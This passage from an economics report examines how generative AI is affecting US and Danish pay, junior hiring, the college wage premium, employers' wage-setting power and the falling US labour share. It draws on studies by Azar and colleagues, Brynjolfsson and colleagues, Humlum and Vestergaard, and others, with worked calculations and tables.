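The government result also depends heavily on weighting. Azar and colleagues give extra weight to some occupations so that the more and less exposed ones are similar in industry, broad type of work and suitability for remote work. With these weights, β averages −0.078 over 2023 to 2025, a decline of 4.6 percent between the two percentiles. Without them, it averages −0.021, a decline of about 1.3 percent. If −0.021 replaced −0.086 in the calculation for the college premium, AI would account for about 7 percent of the fall instead of 28 percent. This comparison is rough because the second paper leaves out most of the economy.

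The strictest tests support the AI explanation. An occupation's pay growth may have slowed nationally for reasons unrelated to AI, so Azar and colleagues also remove each occupation's yearly national trend from the Revelio data. This leaves comparisons between, for instance, two firms whose accountants do slightly different jobs. The average effect on starting pay then grows from β = −0.140 to β = −0.220. A national slump in demand for accountants can't explain this result, though it does depend on small differences in occupational make-up.

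By 2026, starting pay had fallen in relative terms by 7.5 percent for junior positions, 3.2 percent for mid-level positions and a statistically insignificant 1.8 percent for senior positions. Junior pay fell in every age group, with the largest estimated decline among people over 40, so the effect isn't limited to recent graduates.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared firms instead of occupations. It found that average pay fell by 4.5 percent at firms with more exposed jobs, relative to other firms. Starting pay fell by 6.3 percent for junior positions and 5.9 percent for mid-level ones. In the newer version, mid-level workers account for much less of the loss.

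None of these results estimates the college premium. Junior staff in these industries include both new graduates and clerks without a degree, and a fall in the clerks' pay raises the premium. The results also imply that inequality among graduates is growing, since pay falls behind in junior jobs but much less, if at all, in senior ones.

### Fewer job moves and employers' wage-setting power

People in exposed occupations have also become less likely to change employers. Azar and colleagues find that the yearly rate at which workers leave fell by 3.0 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, a difference of nearly a fifth of the rate's earlier level. Almost all of this difference comes from fewer workers moving to another job within 90 days. The number of people who leave and remain out of work did not change detectably, and neither did total employment in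 the government data.

Workers can get higher pay by accepting job offers from other firms or using them to bargain with their current employer. If those offers become scarce, a firm can hold wages down without losing many people, so pay can fall before jobs disappear.

Economists call an employer's power to pay workers less than they add to revenue monopsony power. Azar and colleagues measure it using the separation elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which departures fall when a firm pays 1 percent more. At the average exposure of the most exposed fifth of workers, it dropped from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 2.9 afterwards. A standard formula turns this into a wage gap:

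(value added by the worker − wage) / wage = 1 / (2 × separation elasticity)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because higher pay attracts recruits as well as keeping existing staff. For the most exposed fifth, it gives a gap between the revenue a worker adds and the wage of 10 percent of the wage before ChatGPT and 17 percent afterwards. A worker who adds 110 to a firm's revenue would have earned 100 before and would earn 94 now.

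Azar and colleagues emphasise that the gap grew by 75 percent for the most exposed fifth and 38 percent for the least exposed. But the least exposed fifth started with a much larger gap, which rose from about 27 to 37 percent of the wage. By the same formula, their pay fell by about 7 percent relative to the value they add, compared with 6 percent for the most exposed. If the formula is right, employers' power over both groups increased, but that increase doesn't explain why exposed occupations fell behind.

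Azar and colleagues treat the formula as an illustration because it ignores factors such as bargaining and pay norms. They also acknowledge that workers would become less responsive to pay if firms simply wanted less of the work that AI can do. The drop in job moves is firmer evidence that exposed workers have fewer alternatives.

These explanations differ in how much capital owners gain. If clients pay an analyst's firm less because AI has made analysis cheap, much of the gain goes to the clients. If the analyst's work earns the firm as much as before, but the firm can pay the analyst less because they have no other job to go to, the firm's owners keep the difference.

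Makridis and Johnston, whose research ProMarket summarises, find that wages and employment are rising in industries exposed to generative AI, although most of the extra revenue becomes profit. This is consistent with the wage results of Azar and colleagues, who compare occupations within an industry. Average pay in finance, for example, can rise while pay in its most exposed occupations falls behind pay in the others.

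### Other explanations for the fall

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, shared the premium paper with his readers and commented, "I do not see AI as driving these changes", but gave no reason. But if AI exposure accounts for 28 percent of the fall, something else must account for the other 72 percent, and some of the possible causes could also account for part of the 28 percent.

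One proposed cause is the slower arrival of new technologies, which Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo suggest in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. They traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026). When a technology is new, 57 percent of the jobs connected with it require a degree, but that share falls to 34 percent eighty years later.

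By the paper's count, 25 to 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. The technologies in use are therefore getting older on average, and employers need fewer graduates to work with them. In the model, the premium grows by 32 percent between 1980 and 2010 and then levels off. The same mechanism explains most of the gap in premium growth between cities and rural areas, because new technologies reach dense cities first.

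This is a good explanation for the long stagnation but a weaker one for a sudden fall. The share of jobs requiring a degree drops by only about 0.3 percentage points for each year that a technology ages, so the effect builds over decades. In the model, AI could also raise the premium for a while if it leads to many new tools that graduates learn to use first.

Labour shortages after the pandemic could have acted faster, by pushing up pay in low-paid jobs. The San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* suggests that rising relative pay for high school graduates helped to reduce the gap up to 2022. But the 2022 starting figure of 0.626 already reflects those gains. Shortages could explain the later fall only if the pay of people without degrees had kept catching up for several more years.

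Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms laid off many employees. The higher rates and layoffs could have slowed pay growth for well-educated office workers. Azar and colleagues' wage paper largely addresses this by comparing occupations within the same industry or firm, so higher rates could produce its results only if firms responded by holding down pay in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, the return to schooling falls by 0.0059 when the information sector is excluded, slightly more than when it is included. Higher rates may still have contributed to the overall fall in the premium, since an industry-wide slowdown in finance or technology affects many graduates.

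Remote work spread through many of the occupations exposed to AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that people who started after 2020 in occupations suited to remote work earn about 2 percent less than entrants to other occupations. That pattern began before ChatGPT. But remote work explains little of the wage results from Azar and colleagues. In the government data, controlling for remote work changes β from −0.094 to −0.078, which removes about a sixth of the effect. In the Revelio data, the effect is slightly larger with the control.

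Graduates may also have changed. *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* attributes much of the premium's movement between 1940 and 2020 to changes in how productive workers were. As more people go to college, the average graduate may stand out less from other workers. But the workforce changes slowly as older people retire and younger ones start work, so this is unlikely to have caused a fall of 0.051 in four years.

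Evidence from other countries would help separate these causes, because American labour shortages and layoffs should not lower the premium everywhere. Little of that evidence so far compares pay before and after ChatGPT. For India, *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) finds that salaried graduates earn about 22 percent more for each standard deviation of AI exposure, although the most automatable clerical jobs pay less. This finding compares pay across jobs, so it doesn't show whether pay has changed over time. In the United States, the most exposed quarter of occupations paid almost twice as much as the least exposed quarter before ChatGPT, so a large pay advantage in exposed jobs doesn't rule out a later decline. The Beijing results, in which education raises pay by less where exposure is higher, are closer to the American pattern, but they cover one city and can't show whether the college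 premium has fallen across China.

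## Employment and pay records in the US and Denmark

The college wage premium compares the wages of people who have jobs, so it leaves out graduates who are not hired. If AI reduces entry-level hiring in graduate professions, the premium can rise even while graduates as a group become worse off.

Suppose six senior graduates earn 12 each and four junior graduates earn 7 each. Their average pay is 10, twice the 5 that other workers earn. Firms then fill only two of the four junior posts, and nobody else's pay changes.

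| What happens to the other two juniors | Average graduate pay | Relative to other workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They get the junior posts after all | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| They have no job, so the premium leaves them out | 10.75 | 2.15 |
| They have no job, and the average counts them as earning 0 | 8.60 | 1.72 |
| They take jobs that pay 5 | 9.60 | 1.92 |

Similarly, if firms stop hiring junior clerks without degrees, the average pay of the remaining non-graduates rises and the premium falls. Interpreting the premium therefore requires knowing who is being hired and where those who aren't hired go.

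### Young workers in American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper divides occupations into fifths using Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores and tracks employment in six age groups.

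Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Nothing comparable happened to older workers, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4 percent, because the youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample.

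Firms reduced their employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations mostly by hiring less. Layoffs would have raised the rate at which these workers left their jobs, but that rate fell after 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic's records of Claude use distinguish conversations in which the model does the task (automation) from those in which it helps a person do it (assistance). Where the share of automation was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was 3.6 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for most older groups. Assistance had no clear effect on the youngest group but was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Newer usage data give a similar result for automation, with a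 difference of 8.4 points for the youngest group. The records cover Claude users in general, so they don't show how the firms in the payroll sample use AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. They estimate that employment among young workers fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates changes the estimate to 17.8 points, and controlling for remote work changes it to 15.2. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves it, to 9.1.

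The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young people in graduate occupations generally. But if AI hurt those occupations because it is good at what universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks all have fairly high exposure. Weaker hiring may therefore be removing low-paid people from both groups compared in the college premium, workers with degrees and workers without.

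Base pay has hardly responded. Among new hires aged 22 to 25, starting pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure. This conflicts with the relative fall in junior starting pay that Azar and colleagues found in Revelio's data. The payroll figures come from employers' records, whereas Revelio partly estimates starting pay. But base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, so it could miss some of the adjustment.

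It is also unclear how far the payroll result applies to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large household survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The results differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young people growing faster in exposed occupations. Some young people may have found work with employers outside the ADP sample, but a change in the survey's population weights accounts for part of the difference.

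### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores can't show whether the firms that hire fewer juniors are the ones using AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) count a firm as an adopter once it has advertised for someone to integrate or run generative AI. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,000 firms in their data had done so. These adopters make up only 3.7 percent of the firms but account for about 16 percent of the jobs. The employment figures come from the online CVs of about 65 million people.

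Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no break in trend. The result holds when Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock to the firm's whole workforce. It also holds when they measure time from each firm's first advertisement, with junior employment about 8 percent lower after eight quarters.

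As in the payroll data, the main cause was slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. This fits displacement better than a general cut in spending. Juniors from mid-ranking universities lost more than those from the most and least prestigious ones. If that continues, AI could increase inequality between graduates of different universities.

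The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to make unnecessary. Not hiring a trainee costs less than hiring one and dismissing them two years later. If firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the lost hiring could return.

Many firms use AI without advertising for a specialist, so the comparison group includes AI users, which probably makes the estimate too small. But firms that recruit AI specialists are unusual, and some may have been reorganising around senior staff anyway, which could make the estimate too large. A test of these firms' sensitivity to interest rates found no evidence that monetary policy explains the result.

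### Danish pay records

Denmark has better data on who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. The respondents worked in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting, law, marketing, office work and teaching. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly official records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

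The estimates compare changes over time:

effect = (users' earnings after − before) − (non-users' earnings after − before)

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9 percent more than people who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. This compares people in the same occupation and of the same sex, with similar age and experience. The users already earned that much more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

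Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that chatbots have had close to zero effect on earnings, and they can rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction. They also find no effect on the earnings of daily users or of people who say they save over an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

One reason is that some 85 percent of users spent the saved time on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about one user in six had taken on new kinds of work, such as checking AI output. Teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work detecting homework students had written with one. These are small examples of the new tasks that can offset displacement, though so far employers haven't paid more for them.

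Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The effect was strongest for IT support, weaker for office clerks, and absent in occupations with long formal training, such as teaching and accountancy. The models of easier entry predict this pattern. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but the switchers were too few to affect the average. Only about 3 points of the difference came from moving into a better-paid occupation, and people often change occupation because they have found better pay, with or without AI.

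Early-career employment also fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of employment at workplaces that encouraged use. About 43 percent of workplaces did, so adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8 percent, so at least three quarters of the decline had other causes.

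That limit conflicts with the US result. If junior employment at a Danish workplace fell by 9 percent, as it did at the US adopters, an early-career share of 8 percent would drop by almost 0.7 percentage points, about twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish estimates. The comparison is approximate because the Danish figures define junior workers by age and the US figures define them by position.

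### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, test the American decline using two public sources. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators are administrative records that cover industries, and the Current Population Survey covers occupations. In both, the researchers compare young with older workers and the most exposed fifth of jobs with the rest:

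R = [ln(young, exposed) − ln(young, other)] − [ln(older, exposed) − ln(older, other)]

Each term is the logarithm of the number of people employed. If R falls, young workers have lost more ground in exposed jobs than older workers have. The table gives the change in each term and in R.

| Period and source | Young, exposed | Young, other | Older, exposed | Older, other | Change in R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
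| 2001 recession and aftermath, administrative records | −0.108 | +0.062 | −0.068 | −0.065 | −0.168 |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath, administrative records | −0.259 | −0.090 | −0.077 | −0.101 | −0.193 |
| 2021–22 to the end of 2025, administrative records | −0.143 | +0.082 | +0.023 | +0.069 | −0.178 |
| 2022 to July 2025–September 2026, survey | +0.002 | +0.079 | +0.086 | +0.036 | −0.127 |

The administrative figure of −0.178 is a relative fall of about 16 percent, close to the payroll result. The survey also shows a relative fall, but the number of young people in exposed occupations has not changed. The relative fall occurred because employment grew among young people in other occupations and among older workers in exposed ones.

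The survey result depends on weighting. It shrinks to −0.020 and is no longer statistically significant when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. For example, if an occupation with 900 young workers loses a fifth of them, while ten occupations with 10 each lose none, total young employment falls by 18 percent, but the average fall per occupation is under 2 percent. The smaller survey figure therefore suggests that the decline is not typical of exposed occupations across the country. The figure may also understate the decline, because it excludes any combination in which the survey finds no young workers. The administrative result persists under equal weighting, at −0.202.

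A bigger problem for the AI explanation is that young workers in the same industries fell behind by about as much in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Firms in finance or professional services may cut junior hiring first whenever they need to save money.

However, there was no comparable recession after 2022. Meng and Chen find that R usually changed by between −0.084 and +0.083 in periods without a downturn between 2004 and 2019, so a change of −0.178 is unusual. Older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell in both earlier episodes, but recently it appears to have grown slightly. AI that replaces junior workers and assists senior ones would produce that difference, but so would cautious employers who keep experienced staff and delay hiring.

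Meng and Chen also test whether exposure matters within a sector by randomly reassigning it among the industries of each broad sector. About 12 percent of the reassignments produce a result at least as large as the real one. The decline could therefore reflect trouble in whole sectors more than differences among industries in what AI can do.

They also find that the split between hiring and departures depends on which hires are counted. If every hire counts, including people who leave within the same quarter, hiring contributes −0.046 to the change and departures −0.191. If only hires still employed at the end of the quarter count, the contributions are −0.148 and −0.089. The net effect is the same because very short jobs add equally to both flows. The payroll and CV studies are still good evidence of weaker hiring at the firms they cover, but public statistics can't confirm that weaker hiring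 accounts for most of the national decline.

### Why the American and Danish results differ

The payroll study compares occupations exposed to AI with other occupations, whether or not employers use AI, while the Danish study compares workplaces that encourage AI use with workplaces that don't. If employers hire fewer junior programmers because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they encourage its use now, the decline would appear in the first comparison but not the second. Higher interest rates or weak demand for programmers would produce the same pattern, so the pattern can't show that AI caused the decline.

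Hosseini and Lichtinger's measure of adoption is much more demanding than the Danish one. They count an American firm as an adopter only if it has tried to recruit someone to change how the firm works, while Humlum and Vestergaard count a Danish employer as encouraging AI if it tells staff to use a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no fall in junior jobs at workplaces that combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training, but even those measures may fall far short of redesigning a job so that nobody needs to fill it.

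Timing also explains some of the gap. The Danish records end in December 2024. In the survey that Meng and Chen use, the relative decline averaged only −0.018 up to June 2025 and became large afterwards. In the administrative records, it roughly doubled over the same period. AI agents also improved a great deal after 2024, so the Danish result may be weak evidence about firms that use them now. But the decline at American adopters began in 2023, and early-career jobs in Denmark fell before the Danish records ended.

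Denmark's labour institutions are a weaker explanation for the lack of a pay effect than they might seem. Hiring and firing costs are about as low for Danish firms as for American ones, and most workers in the 11 occupations negotiate pay with their employer every year. Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on pay among software developers and marketers, who bargain individually, or among teachers, whose pay is set by collective agreement.

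Institutions could still affect which workers are harmed elsewhere. Meng and Chen cite French evidence that hiring and terminations both fell for young people in highly exposed permanent jobs. They also cite Swedish research that gives seniority rules as another possible explanation for losses among the young, since under these rules the most recent hires are laid off first. Within the United States, the decline was almost identical in states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions.

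### Young people who were not hired

So far there is little sign that the missing juniors have become unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump from earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but don't count as unemployed raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

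This is compatible with weak hiring in exposed occupations. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment. In Meng and Chen's figures, 72.0 percent of all 22- to 25-year-olds had a job between July 2025 and September 2026, compared with 72.3 percent in 2022. Most of those who would once have entered exposed occupations seem to be working in other occupations, which is closer to the last row of the ten-graduate example than to the second. If those jobs pay less, the measured premium falls.

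Changes in who is employed should have only a small effect on the premium. Suppose people under 26 make up 8 percent of employed graduates and earn 40 percent less than older graduates. If a fifth of them disappeared from the data, average graduate pay would rise by about 0.6 percent, adding 0.006 to the premium. If that fifth instead took jobs paying 30 percent less than their old ones, the premium would fall by about 0.003. The premium fell by 0.051 from 2022 to 2026, so these changes can't explain much of the fall, and it would not have been much larger without them.

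The effect could grow as these cohorts age. People who start in worse jobs often earn less for years, which would hold down average graduate pay. But firms that train few juniors now will have fewer experienced staff to choose from in the 2030s. The juniors who were hired may then be able to demand higher pay, unless AI can do senior work by that time.

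## The US labour share and the ownership of capital

The labour share measures how much of the economy's income goes to workers in total, which wage and employment records can't show because they compare workers with one another. In the United States, it is at its lowest on record. Workers received 52.8 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Most of the decline happened before generative AI, and AI has probably contributed only a little to the latest fall so far.

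### The record low and its history

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), cited the figure in a November 2026 speech on AI and inequality. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the labour share had stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Much of the decline had happened by 2010. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and most readings since 2010 between 54 and 57 percent.

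The series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), though news reports often describe it as workers' share of national income. It excludes farming, government, non-profit organisations and households, including the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Pay includes employers' contributions to benefits as well as wages.

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) summarises the bureau's third-quarter figures, published in November, but doesn't give the labour share. Unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) fell at a yearly rate of 0.7 percent. The labour share is unit labour costs divided by the price of output, so it fell again unless prices dropped at least as fast. If prices rose at a yearly rate of 3 percent, the share would be about 52.3 percent.

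A wider measure has already reached a new low, with employees' pay at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (the total income from production in the whole economy) in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is lower partly because it counts none of self-employed people's income as pay, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that the share fell by three points between the two quarters.

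### Pay, productivity and prices

The labour share can be written as

labour share = (hourly pay × hours) / (price × output) = real hourly pay / productivity

The labour share falls whenever productivity (output per hour) grows faster than real hourly pay (hourly pay divided by the price of what firms produce). If productivity rises by 2.5 percent in a year and real hourly pay by 1 percent, a share of 54 percent becomes 54 × 1.01/1.025, or 53.2 percent. After ten years at these rates, real hourly pay would be about 10 percent higher, but the labour share would be 46.6 percent.

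In 2026, prices have mattered as much as productivity. The table gives the bureau's figures for the business sector (nonfarm business plus farming).

| Growth in | Second quarter of 2026, yearly rate | Year to the second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Productivity | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Price of output | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices | −3.4% | −0.3% |

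These growth rates imply that the share fell by about 1.5 percent in the second quarter, which would take it from 53.7 to 52.9 percent. Productivity growth accounts for only a fifth of that drop. The rest came from firms' prices rising much faster than pay. Over the whole year, productivity growth accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the share.

Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes the inflation of spring and summer 2026 to oil. Expensive oil raises oil producers' profits without raising their wage bills much, so some of the latest drop in the labour share may reverse if oil gets cheaper. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations can't keep rising at the annual rate of 43 percent seen in the second quarter.

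Hourly pay in nonfarm businesses, adjusted for consumer prices, was 0.1 percent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while productivity was 2.2 percent higher.

The labour share was about 54.6 percent in early 2024 and hardly changed over the next fifteen months. It then fell by 1.8 points in a year, to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The earlier figures are estimates, calculated by dividing the bureau's index of unit labour costs by its index of output prices and scaling the result to the 2026 share. Three quarters of the total decline from 60 percent, the bottom of the old range, had happened by early 2024.

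### Why the share fell after 2000

*Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports estimates by Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala that the US labour share has fallen by about 7.5 percentage points since the 1990s. Duggirala attributes 40 percent of that fall, or 3 points, to the way the government counts wages and profits.

One of the distortions comes from taxes. A 1986 reform encouraged business owners to reorganise their companies as partnerships or similar firms, whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. A consultant who used to draw a salary of 200,000 from her own company might now draw 100,000 and take the rest as profit. Her work and total income are the same, but the labour share falls.

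Depreciation has a similar effect. The official share divides pay by gross output, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose a firm's output is worth 100, of which workers receive 60, replacing equipment takes 10 and the owners keep 30. The firm then switches to software and computers that wear out faster. Output rises to 105 and replacement takes 15, while workers still receive 60 and owners 30. The labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, although the owners are no richer. If depreciation is subtracted from output, the share is 67 percent both before and after the switch.

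The third item on Duggirala's list is pay in shares, which the bureau counts when employees gain full ownership of the shares or exercise their options, not when the firm grants them. As firms pay more in shares, the official figures increasingly understate what highly paid employees earn.

Self-employment also makes the level of the share uncertain. Nobody can observe how much of a self-employed person's income comes from their work, so the bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour for their labour as employees in the same sector. If employees earn $40 an hour, a self-employed architect who works 2,000 hours and makes $150,000 is counted as receiving $80,000 for labour and $70,000 for capital. A self-employed driver who works the same hours and makes $50,000 is also counted as receiving $80,000 for labour, and the $30,000 difference is counted as a loss on capital.

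Duggirala considers the remaining 4.5 points a real transfer of income. Lichtenberg lists the causes as higher markups, automation, and workers' weaker bargaining power as unions shrank and employers became more concentrated. The labour share alone can't separate these causes, because very different events produce almost the same number. In this example, a firm starts with sales of 100, a wage bill of 60 and capital costs of 40:

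| Change | Sales | Wages | Labour share | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 60 | 60% | |
| Software costing 4 replaces work costing 6, and the firm passes on the saving | 98 | 54 | 55% | Customers and the software's supplier |
| The firm raises its prices by 10 percent and sells as much as before | 110 | 60 | 55% | The firm's owners |
| The firm cuts pay by 10 percent because its workers have few other offers | 100 | 54 | 54% | The firm's owners |

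The return on capital helps distinguish these explanations, because higher markups and lower pay both raise it, while automation doesn't always. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital in US nonfinancial corporations moved to a higher level around the pandemic and was unusually high up to early 2026. This suggests market power but doesn't rule out automation, which also raises the return in the British simulation. In either case, the shift began too early for generative AI to be the original cause.

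Matthew Rognlie found that housing accounted for much of the measured rise in the capital share. It can explain less here because the series excludes owner-occupied homes, though it includes companies that let property.

### Estimates of AI's part

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much generative AI has lowered the US labour share. The share has fallen 1.8 points since early 2024, and the available evidence suggests that generative AI accounts for much less than that.

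Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, more cautious hiring after the pandemic, and investment. Long-run figures support him. Productivity in nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. For most of the twentieth century, the labour share held steady at that pace of growth because pay kept up. Over the past year, by contrast, real pay has been unusually weak, and high inflation explains much of that weakness.

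The job cuts that US employers attribute to AI are too few to matter for the national labour share. Employers announced 617,189 cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, including only 1,265 in October, according to the Taiwanese news report *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). The United States has about 160 million jobs. Even if all 121,401 workers had earned average pay and never found other work, the labour share would have dropped by about 0.04 percentage points. Employers can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

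Slower pay growth could matter more than lost jobs. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate that full exposure lowers relative pay by 0.021 to 0.086 log points. If the average dollar of pay goes to an occupation with an exposure of 0.3, these estimates imply that total pay would fall by 0.6 to 2.6 percent, or 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points of the labour share.

The upper figure is probably too high because it assumes that AI caused the whole gap, that workers in other occupations gained nothing, and that firms passed none of the savings on to customers. The timing doesn't fit well either. In the government's pay data, exposed occupations had already fallen furthest behind in 2024, but the labour share didn't begin its latest fall until the second half of 2025.

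AI could also affect the labour share through investment. US net imports of the large computers used in AI data centres reached a yearly rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to census data cited by Roytburg. If firms keep buying at that rate, they will eventually spend the full amount each year on replacing old machines. If they recover the extra $400 billion from customers, the labour share would fall by about 0.8 points. In the official series, this would look like a transfer to capital owners even if they earned nothing beyond their costs.

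Barr also sees "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but warns that the labour share could keep falling if a few companies capture most of the gains. Daco thinks it could fall below 50 percent. But Daco also says that the internet boom of the 1990s enriched a handful of firms first, and that wages rose later as cheaper software spread through the economy. The labour share could recover in the same way, though AI needs far more capital than earlier software did.

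### How wealth is distributed

The richest tenth of US households hold nearly three quarters of all household wealth, the richest 1 percent about a third, and the poorer half only 2 percent. 方 attributes these figures to survey data quoted by Barr. They indicate how the gains from a shift from pay to capital income might be divided among households.

Nonfarm businesses produce about $25 trillion a year, so one percentage point of their output is $250 billion. Suppose that amount moves from wages to capital, that households receive it in proportion to their wealth, and that there are 130 million households. The result is roughly:

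| Households | Share of wealth | Extra capital income per household and year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richest 1 percent | 33% | $63,000 |
| Next 9 percent | 41% | $8,800 |
| Next 40 percent | 24% | $1,200 |
| Poorer half | 2% | $80 |

The average household would lose about $1,900 in pay. Most households below the richest tenth would therefore be worse off, unless output grew enough to make up for the loss.

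The calculation probably understates how concentrated the gains would be among Americans. Much of middle-income households' wealth is in their homes, which earn nothing extra when business profits rise. Lichtenberg cites Federal Reserve data showing that the richest tenth hold the vast majority of company shares and mutual funds. But some of the money would go to taxes and foreign shareholders, so the dollar amounts for all four groups are too high.

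Estimates of wealth concentration also vary with the data. In a July 2026 speech, Barr put the richest tenth's share at 59 percent and the poorer half's at less than 3 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Wealth can't have become that much more concentrated in four months, so the two speeches must use different sources or definitions. At 59 percent, the richest tenth would receive about $148 billion of the $250 billion instead of $185 billion.

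### Pensions and small shareholders

Many workers own shares through a pension, so some of the income that shifts from wages to profits returns to them as investors, mainly through defined-contribution pensions. With a defined-benefit pension, the promised amount stays the same, and higher profits mostly reduce what the employer has to pay in. Surveys of household wealth usually include defined-contribution accounts but leave out defined-benefit pensions and state benefits. Counting these would make wealth look more equal, even though they don't give their holders a larger share of rising profits.

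Phillips notes that working Americans have also bought more shares since the pandemic, helped by commission-free phone apps. But a small holding does little to protect someone against lower pay. A worker who earns $60,000 and takes a 5 percent pay cut loses $3,000 a year. If shares pay 4 percent of their value a year and higher profits raise that income by a fifth, each $100,000 of shares brings in an extra $800, so the worker would need $375,000 of shares to make up the loss.
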